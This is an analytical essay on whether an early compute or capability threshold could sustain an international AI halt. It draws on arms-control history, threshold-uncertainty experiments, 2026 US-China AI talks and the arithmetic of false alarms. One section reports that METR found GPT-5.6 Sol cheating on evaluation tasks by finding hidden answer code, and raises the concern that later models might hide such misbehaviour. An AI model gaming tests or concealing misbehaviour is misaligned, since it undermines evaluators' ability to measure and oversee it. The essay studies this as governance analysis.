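Weapons history offers a rough test. If states accept limits more readily before an advantage is in sight, they should have accepted limits on weapons whose military value nobody had yet shown, and they sometimes did.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars its parties from placing nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space, and in 1962 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of "global rockets" that could attack from any direction. The United States had more long-range missiles. Neither country had a bomb in orbit, and American officials doubted that they wanted one. They expected an orbiting bomb to be less accurate, more expensive and harder to control than a missile in a silo, and it would pass over its target only at certain times. In 1962 Washington announced that it had no programme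 to put such weapons in orbit. The treaty formalised that restraint but did not ban the military uses of space that both sides valued, including spy satellites and missiles that cross space.

The Soviet Union then built a weapon that came close to the limit. Its fractional orbital missile entered a low orbit, which let it approach the United States from the south, where there was little radar. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, revealed the project in November 1967 and said it didn't violate the treaty, because the warhead came down before completing an orbit. The Soviet Union deployed the missile in small numbers.

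The 1977 convention on environmental modification bans the hostile use of techniques that alter natural processes, such as making rain or triggering earthquakes, if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. The United States had the most practical experience, having flown about 2,600 cloud-seeding missions over Indochina between 1967 and 1972 to muddy North Vietnamese supply routes. Officials later told the Senate that rainfall might have risen by up to 30% in some places, but they couldn't verify it. After journalists exposed the flights, senators pressed for a treaty, and in 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts. The United States gave up a weapon that had embarrassed it and that it couldn't show had worked. The convention doesn't restrict research, and rainmaking on a small enough scale arguably remains legal.

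Blinding lasers were closer to being useful. By 1995 a Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser that could damage eyesight from kilometres away, and the American army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser. Sweden and the Red Cross had campaigned for a ban, which the Pentagon resisted until that autumn. It changed its position partly because others could use cheap lasers against American pilots and soldiers, and it cancelled the rifle laser. The protocol that states adopted in October 1995 bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies kept the lasers they depended on to measure distances and guide bombs, even though these can also blind people by accident.

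These cases fit the claim that early limits are easier to agree on, but they fit another explanation just as well. In each, the key governments had decided that the weapon was of little use or would be more useful to someone else. They may have agreed because they didn't want it, in which case the timing made no difference.

They also agreed to much less than a halt. The space treaty restricts where weapons may be placed, and the other two restrict what armies may do with them. None of the three forbids a government to develop the technology. A state that changed its mind could have the weapon fairly quickly, so it gave up little by signing. An AI halt would require states to give up development itself, a much larger concession even at an early threshold.

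### A hydrogen bomb and a missile

In April 1952 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, appointed a disarmament panel led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the building of the first atomic bomb. The United States was about to test the first hydrogen bomb. Some members, especially the engineer Vannevar Bush, wanted the government to postpone the test and first seek an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test such a weapon.

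The proposal had several of the features that supporters of an early threshold want. The limit was easy to define, and states could detect a large explosion without sending inspectors. A violation would have been obvious long before the violator had a stockpile. The United States also had some protection against Soviet cheating. By later estimates, it held around 800 atomic bombs to the Soviet Union's 50, and it could have resumed its own programme within months.

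In October 1952, President Truman's advisers rejected a proposal to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test. The defence secretary, Robert Lovett, wanted the idea dropped and any papers on it destroyed. Although no hydrogen bomb had yet been tested, officials expected a working one to be enormously powerful. They also feared that Moscow was developing its own, and they distrusted any agreement with Stalin. The test went ahead on 1 November and released about 700 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear weapon in August 1953 and a bomb of the modern type in 1955, so the American lead lasted about three years.

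Nobody asked the Soviet government to accept a limit, so its answer is unknown. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and pressed on. If he was right, no agreement was possible, however early Washington proposed one.

The other refusal concerned MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target. Flight tests were the natural thing to limit, because other countries could observe them but could not tell from satellite photographs how many warheads a missile carried. Once testing was complete, a ban would have been very hard to verify. The United States began test flights in August 1968, about five years before the Soviet Union.

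American planners wanted multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) to overwhelm Soviet missile defences and to cover more targets without building more missiles. In April 1970, however, the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging the president to seek a mutual suspension of tests of offensive and defensive strategic weapons. That same month, in arms talks in Vienna, the United States offered to ban both the testing and the deployment of MIRVs, on condition of on-site inspections that Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but to allow testing. The American offer would have stopped the Soviet Union before it had tested any MIRVs, while the Soviet offer would have let it catch up. Each government proposed a limit that suited its own position in the race, and neither proposal was adopted.

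The United States began deploying missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) in June 1970. Five years later the Soviet Union was doing the same, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads, which came to worry American planners greatly. Henry Kissinger, who had run American policy in the arms talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences of a world with MIRVs more carefully. Had the United States looked further ahead, it might have accepted a limit on them. A government that foresees an advantage may still accept a limit if it also foresees that its lead will end.

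The five cases suggest that the value governments expected from a weapon mattered more than how early somebody proposed the limit. American officials, for example, refused the hydrogen bomb standstill before any such bomb had exploded. But five cases chosen for their relevance can't show much. A case in which governments gave up a weapon early, despite expecting it to be decisive, would settle the question.

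The nearest example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defences before either had one that worked. A defence that could stop a nuclear attack would have changed the balance of power more than almost any other weapon. But both governments also expected any such defence to fail, because an attacker could add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. They had also just declined to ban MIRVs, which made adding warheads even easier by letting one missile carry several.

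Current AI resembles the hydrogen bomb more than cloud seeding, at least in what leaders say they expect of it. An early threshold would work best with governments that see little military advantage in AI, as the Pentagon saw little in putting bombs in orbit. Few in Washington or Beijing now talk about AI that way.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The historical cases concern the strategic advantage at stake. Fear of a shared catastrophe might hold an agreement together even when that advantage is tempting, and economists who study climate change have tested this idea.

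In the standard model, countries can avoid a climate catastrophe if their combined emissions cuts are large enough. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, shows that a treaty can easily coordinate them if everyone knows exactly how large the cuts must be and the benefit of avoiding catastrophe is high relative to the cost. Each country then knows that cutting less than its share would bring on the catastrophe. If nobody knows where the tipping point lies, coordination typically collapses.

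Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes no such difference. For AI, this suggests that disputes over whether an accident would kill millions or everyone matter less to cooperation than disputes over which model would cause it. The finding doesn't apply to people who expect no catastrophe.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the theory on 500 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten for real money. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. A player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15 from a separate fund of €20. Players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, both non-binding, before buying their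 chips.

The versions of the game differed only in how precisely the players knew the number of chips required. In one version it was 150. In the others, the computer picked it at random from a range centred on 150, after everyone had bought their chips.

| Chips required | Groups that certainly avoided catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
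| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 version, the six groups that had not guaranteed they would avoid catastrophe still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. When the range was 140 to 160, catastrophe occurred every time. The results differ so sharply because of the value of the last expensive chip, which costs a player €0.95 after the €0.05 it pays back. With a range of ten chips, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the player, more than the chip costs. With a range of twenty, it lowers the chance by only 5 points, worth €0.75, so the player is better off letting somebody else pay. The model puts the dividing line at a range of 15.8 chips, and the players behaved almost exactly as it predicts.

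In real negotiations, better information may arrive partway through. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, simulated this with a longer game played by 240 people in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could pay in $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the requirement, its members lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew the requirement was $120. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of these received an unexpected warning in round six that narrowed the range.

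Measured against a $120 benchmark, 90% of the groups that knew the requirement paid in enough, compared with 30% of those that knew only the original range. The share was 40% among groups whose warning narrowed the range to $84–156, and 70% among those whose warning narrowed it to $108–132. With ten groups in each version, even the difference between 70% and 30% could be due to chance. The narrower warning clearly increased what people paid after they received it, but only two of the ten groups reached $132, the amount that would have made them safe, though it required just $22 from each player.

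These results are discouraging for any plan that relies on fear of the danger point to hold a halt together. Cooperation needed the estimated range for that point to be within about 10% of the true value. The limits in AI treaty proposals differ by a factor of ten thousand, though that reflects disagreement about policy as well as danger. Having only two main powers doesn't help in the model, because its dividing line doesn't depend on the number of players. But two governments would probably find it easier to talk than ten strangers in a laboratory.

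A halt threshold can solve part of this problem. If states agree on a figure such as 10²⁵ FLOP, everyone knows what counts as a violation. The states don't have to agree on where the danger begins, only on a limit safely below it. In the experiments, players who faced a wide range disagreed about both what to aim for and whether to pay, and an agreed number resolves the first disagreement.

An agreed limit doesn't deter states by itself. A state that trains a model slightly above it suffers no disaster, and setting the limit early makes this worse, because the further the limit is below the dangerous level, the less a state risks by going slightly over. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when nature doesn't deter countries, they need penalties of their own. They give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries outside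 the agreement. An AI agreement could similarly restrict chip sales to states that refuse to join.

The laboratory game also left out rivalry. Players in Magdeburg gained nothing by pushing the group past the tipping point except the value of a few chips. A state that pushes AI further may gain an advantage over the others before AI becomes dangerous, so the real problem is probably harder than the one the students failed to solve.

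### The leader has more to give up

Rivalry also divides the parties, because an early threshold is worth less to a state that is ahead than to one that is behind. In the look-ahead example, there is a 30% chance that one of the two states wins and the other loses 100. A leader that expects to win 80% of the time gains 24 on average and loses 6. After subtracting 11 for catastrophe and collapse, it still gains 7, so it would rather race. The laggard expects to win 20% of the time and loses 29 overall, so it strongly prefers the halt.

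A bargain is possible in principle. If the laggard offered the leader something worth more than 7 and less than 29, both would do better than by racing. China could, for example, offer reliable supplies of rare earths, or accept inspections that reveal more about its programme than it learns about the American one. But a laggard that expected the halt to keep it in second place would also want compensation, and this calculation leaves that out.

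Plan A, the scenario in which the United States and China raise a shared ceiling together, mostly compensates China. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that it makes the agreement attractive to Beijing by giving Chinese firms access to algorithms, time to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment by treaty. Friedman thinks the scenario confuses a shared fear with a bargain both sides would want to keep, and that inspections can't help if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

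Friedman also doubts that the Chinese leadership will want a deal once it understands the danger, because it might still prefer weaker AI that it controls to stronger AI that it shares with foreign inspectors. A US president would need Congress for money and legislation and the Senate for a formal treaty, and companies could go to court. Friedman quotes the scenario's estimate that its agreement would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. He proposes starting instead with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can take back.

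Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, questions whether China will see itself as the laggard. China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else, and a rising power may not believe that a few months' lag in AI will ruin it. One of the scenario's authors conceded in reply that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but said it would strengthen America's, because the party falling behind generally wants a deal more.

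The best time to set an early threshold may be when neither government is sure of winning, whatever the level of capability. This was roughly true of nuclear arms in the early 1970s, when the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers of missiles. It isn't obviously true of AI, since the United States believes it is ahead and China may believe it will be.

The same critic points out that Plan A has no procedure for deciding what to forbid. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators think it is fine, and the two presidents argue until Xi gives way. The critic suspects that any procedure acceptable to one country would be unacceptable to the other. A threshold set in advance would avoid only the arguments its drafters foresaw. A limit on training compute, for example, wouldn't have covered the Chinese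 discovery.

### What the two governments had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China, which would have to make such a bargain, first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. By 24 September 2026, the Trump administration had held its own AI dialogue with China, according to Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

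After Xi's summit in Washington that week, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious incidents. China's one-page statement also mentioned the channel and a November dialogue on AI, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In a speech in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Shared testing methods would help any later agreement based on what models can do.

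Trump and Xi reached the understanding that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI at their meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent said that it covered major military operations and had nothing to do with the competition over AI, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in data centres abroad.

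Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account of the meeting named no limits on military systems. The United States hasn't explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has said how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

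None of this limits what either country may develop. As in the easier treaties of the Cold War, each side promised not to do something it had little wish to do. Few generals want to hand AI the decision to start a war, and both armies can go on building the systems that advise them. Chris McGuire, a former official on the National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which he thinks complicates any cooperation.

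Relations between the United States and China were fairly calm at the end of 2026. Trump and Xi were about to meet for the fourth time that year, and their armed forces had held talks on avoiding unsafe encounters at sea. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's senior policy official, said that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" and was open to bargaining, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He also said that the United States insists on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. If his government views AI the same way, it will want any limit to preserve an American lead.

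The incident channel comes nearest to a threshold. In September it wasn't clear what kind of incident would justify using it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might qualify. Like a halt, the channel would require both sides to define an event, trust each other's reporting, and act when it occurred, but a false alarm would lead only to an awkward phone call.

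## How reliable is an early warning, and what do false alarms cost?

A false alarm at a halt threshold would stop every party's training for months or years. An early threshold would produce more false alarms, because dangerous systems are rarer at lower levels of capability and because evaluators would have to test for precursor abilities, such as answering questions about virology, when no system can yet do the harm itself.

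### The same test at two thresholds

Suppose evaluators have a test that catches 90% of dangerous systems and clears 90% of safe ones. They use it on 1,000 systems at an early threshold, where 2% are dangerous. The test catches 18 of the 20 dangerous systems, but it also flags 98 of the 980 safe ones, so only about 16% of the alarms are right. At a late threshold, where 30% are dangerous, the same test catches 270 dangerous systems and wrongly flags 70 safe ones, so about 79% of the alarms are right.

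An alarm that is probably wrong can still justify a halt if ignoring a real danger would be bad enough. Let P be the chance that the alarm is right, M the cost of a missed alarm and F the cost of a false one. A halt pays when

P × M > (1 − P) × F

M therefore has to be more than 98/18, or about 5.4, times F at the early threshold, but only about a quarter of F at the late one. Someone who thinks a dangerous system could kill millions of people will easily accept that M is more than 5.4 times F, though someone who expects a costly but recoverable cyberattack may not.

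A needless halt probably does more harm at the late threshold, though, because a state may give up a strategic advantage for nothing. In the earlier example of one more generation, the expected prize was fifteen times as large at that threshold. If the harm from a false alarm grew in the same proportion, a missed alarm would have to be 3.9 times as harmful as an early false alarm. That isn't far below 5.4, so most of the benefit of waiting for better evidence would disappear.

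A state that ignores an early alarm may get another chance to stop. If a later test would stop 90% of dangerous systems in time, ignoring the early alarm about one leads to catastrophe only one time in ten, and the catastrophe would have to be 54 times as bad as a false alarm to justify stopping now. But that assumes states would obey the later alarm. If the advantage had become too tempting by then, the factor would go back to 5.4. Acting on weak evidence therefore makes most sense for people who already doubt that governments would obey a later alarm.

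Supporters of an early threshold want to stop before somebody builds a dangerous system, so they could object that the example should count a halt as a false alarm only if the next generation or two would also have been safe. If the chance of danger over that longer stretch were 10% instead of 2%, half the alarms would be right. But predicting what a model's successors will do is harder than testing the model, so the test would probably make more mistakes.

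The risk of a false halt also grows with the number of systems tested, since one alarm would stop everybody. If developers put ten safe systems through this test in a year, there is a 65% chance that it flags at least one.

The real error rates of early-warning tests are unknown. To measure how often a test catches dangerous systems, evaluators would need a set of systems they knew to be dangerous, and nobody has one.

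### Safeguards switched on without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. Anthropic's policy requires these protections when a model reaches a set level of capability, or when the company can't yet say that it is far enough below that level. The protections include filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model.

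OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run programs. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the model as "High" in biological capability, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, though OpenAI says it had no definitive evidence of this.

The model's results varied by test. On questions about fixing mistakes in published laboratory procedures, it scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On practical know-how, it beat at least 80% of experts. On virology questions it did no better than earlier models, but even GPT-4o, from 2024, beat the average human score. GPT-4o would have triggered a threshold based on the virology questions, while one based on the laboratory procedures would not have been triggered at all. OpenAI also warns that such tests give only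 a lower bound on ability, because better prompting or further training might bring out more.

OpenAI's main reason for caution was that its previous models had already been close to the threshold. Each new model improved only a little, but several small improvements together could cross it. That is a good argument for setting a threshold early, because a company that waits for one obviously dangerous step may never see one. But the argument applies equally to every small step, so it doesn't help a company choose between them.

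OpenAI made the same precautionary decision for the reasoning version of GPT-5. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who thought releasing ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for acting before it had proof.

Both companies in effect switched from asking whether a model was dangerous to asking whether they could rule out danger. That rule misses fewer dangerous systems but flags many more safe ones. If it caught 99% of dangerous systems at the early threshold and cleared only half of the safe ones, about 4% of alarms would be right. Halting on every alarm would then be worthwhile only if missing a dangerous system did at least about 25 times as much harm as a false alarm.

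The companies could accept those odds because the safeguards were a small burden. Anthropic's filters sometimes block legitimate questions and need a moderate amount of extra computing, and the company says it may remove the protections if the model turns out not to need them. Both companies kept selling their models and training new ones. A halt would end that training, so the companies' willingness to take precautions on weak evidence is little guide to whether states would halt on similar evidence.

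### A laboratory trial of novices

A better way to find out whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology is to test them in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and gave the other 76 only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

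Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. The AI group did better on growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But people in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users thought less of their models at the end than in the second week.

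The trial was too small to settle much, though its result looks reassuring. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74-fold (AI lowering the success rate) to 2.62-fold.

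The models included two that had prompted the precautions, Claude Opus 4 and, for the last few weeks, GPT-5, but the trial can't show whether those precautions were false alarms. The effect of a 1.4-fold improvement would depend on how many people were trying. The researchers supplied the materials and equipment, and nobody had to carry out the whole process, so success in a real project would probably be rarer still. But a determined group with more practice at using AI might get much more help than students with four hours' training.

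The trial does show how far test scores can be from practical danger. Hong and colleagues chose these models for their high scores on biology tests, with some scoring above experts. Experts wrote many of the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. A halt threshold based on such scores would have triggered a halt well before AI clearly helped novices in the laboratory.

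Direct evidence is also slow to arrive. The results came out six months after the trial ended, by which time newer models had replaced the ones it tested. If a halt threshold required this kind of proof, decisions to halt would always rest on evidence about the previous generation of models.

### One model, three time horizons

Measurements of automated AI research have a different problem, which is that the model being tested can cheat. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for the kind of task the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

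When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model found hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how it treats these attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
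|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The middle range runs from less than two days of a programmer's work that the model can do to more than five years. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, was much tighter, at 2 hours 42 minutes with a range from 75 minutes to just under six hours.

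Suppose a treaty had set its halt threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it on METR's standard method and above it on the other two. A government that wanted its companies to continue would insist on counting the cheating as failure, and its rival would insist on one of the other methods. Each could defend its choice. A model that breaks into the answer key hasn't done the task, but it has done something most programmers couldn't, and negotiators might well want to count that.

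METR still concluded from other test scores OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI progress, that the model could not fully automate AI research. That judgement is sensible, but it rests partly on the assumption that the model is on trend, which an alarm is supposed to check. OpenAI also reviewed the post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on its private information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions and warns readers not to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight.

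Good behaviour could be harder to interpret than cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so obvious, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to hide their misbehaviour, which Kokotajlo also fears.

### What 166 experts wanted from a threshold

Before most of these measurements existed, researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts how to set thresholds (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They invited 379 people, and 166 took part in the autumn of 2024. The participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

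Participants agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and the people affected.

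The experts agreed much less on the questions that matter most for a halt. They were most divided over the statement that some thresholds should use training compute. Next came the statement that capability thresholds should determine whether development pauses, which scored only 0.50, with more than a fifth of respondents neutral. They were keener on pausing when a model crosses a "red line", an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards (1.27), or when a company can't provide adequate safeguards for a capability that has crossed a threshold (0.83). Experts therefore seem fairly comfortable with pausing once a model is dangerous, but unsure about pausing earlier.

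Most participants also agreed that weak model tests make capability thresholds hard to set (1.21), although those from private companies were much less concerned about this (0.67) than the others (1.46). The average score was exactly zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically forbid a model's release. A halt threshold is the same kind of automatic rule, with far larger consequences.

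The survey has limits as evidence about treaties. It concerned companies and regulators, not rival states, and more than 60% of the participants who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain or France. It did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this omission may have made thresholds seem desirable.

### Do people ignore the next warning?

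A false alarm may also make people trust later warnings less. Bostrom's worry that a badly run pause could discredit the idea of pausing depends on this effect, and the best evidence on it comes from tornado warnings. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so an early AI alarm that was right 16% of the time would not be much worse than warnings people already live with.

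*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, the paper estimated 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries, other things being equal. Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters couldn't save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes. But they had data only on casualties, not on whether people ignored the warnings.

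Surveys give mixed results on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed residents within a month of a tornado warning. People in counties where a larger share of warnings were false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or done anything else to protect themselves. They estimated that a share ten percentage points higher lowered the odds of acting by about 18%. They urge caution, partly because much of the earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no such effect.

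*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) also found no sign that false alarms make people ignore later warnings. It used four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The actual false-alarm ratio where people lived did not predict whether they had acted on a warning, and those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act. After imagining a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, although 44% said they would be more critical of them. People don't always do what they say in surveys, and almost 90% of warnings in the region were false alarms, so the study mostly compared places with high false-alarm ratios to places with even higher ones.

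Both surveys found that people had little idea how often their local warnings were wrong. Participants in the study by Lim and colleagues guessed 39%. Nearly two-thirds of the people Trainor and colleagues questioned rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10.

Governments would probably know their record of false alarms much better than households do, because officials would have read the reports on the last halt and opponents would remind them of it, much as they now cite GPT-2 and the 2023 letter. A household that shelters needlessly loses a few minutes, and its neighbours gain nothing by ignoring the siren, whereas a government that halts could lose ground to rivals that don't. The household also learns within the hour whether a tornado came, and Lim and colleagues found that people mostly felt relief and gratitude when none did. An AI halt would offer no such moment of relief.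 False alarms could therefore do more damage among governments than among households.

AI halts would also be far rarer, since nobody is proposing dozens of them, and a government might judge one mistaken halt on its own merits. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, 41% of people described a false alarm as a reasonable warning that didn't come true, and 35% as a warning without good cause. Governments could split the same way over a mistaken halt, depending on the evidence they had seen beforehand.

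Trying too hard to avoid false alarms can also do harm. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters came to blame false alarms for some of the deaths in the 2011 tornado season. In Birmingham, Alabama, almost 80% of warnings had been false. The weather service then tried to issue fewer of them. Lim and colleagues note that false alarms have fallen since 2012, but so have the share of tornadoes that forecasters detect and the notice they give. Another study they cite found that missed tornadoes also reduce trust in the service. A halt threshold raised to avoid embarrassing false alarms could likewise lose its credibility after a single accident it failed to warn of.

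### Fewer false alarms, at a price

At an early threshold, clearing more safe systems makes alarms much more reliable than catching more dangerous ones does. In the example, catching 99% of dangerous systems instead of 90% would increase the share of alarms that are correct from about 16% to 17%. Clearing 99% of safe systems instead of 90% would increase it to about 65%.

If no single test is that good, evaluators could combine several. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 systems at the early threshold, 20 of them dangerous, if evaluators had two such tests whose errors were independent. The last column gives how many times worse missing a dangerous system must be than a false alarm for the halts to do more good than harm on average.

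| Rule | Dangerous systems caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Cost ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt every system at this level, without a test | 20 | 980 | 2% | 49 |
| Halt if one test flags it | 18 | 98 | 16% | 5.4 |
| Halt if either of two tests flags it | 19.8 | 186 | 10% | 9.4 |
| Halt only if both tests flag it | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% | 0.6 |

A pure compute threshold works roughly like the first row. Requiring both tests to be positive eliminates nine in ten false alarms but misses almost one dangerous system in five, compared with one in ten for a single test. Treaty drafters who add indicators therefore have to decide whether one is enough to trigger the halt or several are required.

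The calculation is also too optimistic about confirmed alarms, because real tests don't make independent mistakes. A model that has memorised a lot of biology will do well on every written biology test, and one that cheats on one set of software tasks will probably cheat on another. If the second test repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only about a quarter of the confirmed alarms would be right. It would help more to combine different kinds of evidence, such as written tests with laboratory trials, or software tasks with records of how much AI speeds up a company's own research, but this evidence takes months to gather or requires access to company secrets.

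A warning level below the halt threshold would provide some of that time. A developer whose model reached it would have to report this, allow more testing and add safeguards, while training continued. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, participants favoured these milder responses over pausing. If the frontier advances twelvefold a year in equivalent compute, as estimated earlier, a warning level at a tenth of the halt threshold would give about eleven months' notice. Companies would have the same notice, and some would use it to rush to finish their largest training runs before the halt.

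Shorter halts would reduce the harm from each false alarm. If harm is proportional to length, a three-month halt does a quarter as much harm as a year-long one. Halting would then be worthwhile if a missed alarm did only about 1.4 times as much harm as a needless year-long halt, instead of 5.4 times. That works only if three months is long enough to learn something. The novice trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, on top of the time spent designing it and recruiting participants, and its results were still inconclusive. Companies can also use a short halt to prepare their next run, as critics of the six-month pause pointed out in 2023.

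States could combine the two ideas by starting a short halt on the first alarm and extending it only if a second, independent team confirmed the result. In the example, 116 systems in 1,000 would trigger a short halt, and about 26 would trigger a long one. The confirming team would need full access to the model, including versions without safety filters, and the freedom to publish what it found. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the access but was not entirely free to publish. Between rival states, access is harder to arrange, because a Chinese team could confirm an American alarm only by closely examining the kind of model Washington least wants China to see.

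## Does an early threshold hold once it is reached?

When developers reach an early threshold, the model that triggers the halt will probably be harmless, and people may already be using one almost as good. Companies will immediately have to cancel training runs for which they have bought chips and hired staff, and their investors will notice the same week. The next model will look like a better product with only slightly more risk, and nobody will be able to name a person the halt has saved, so raising the threshold a little will seem like a sensible compromise.

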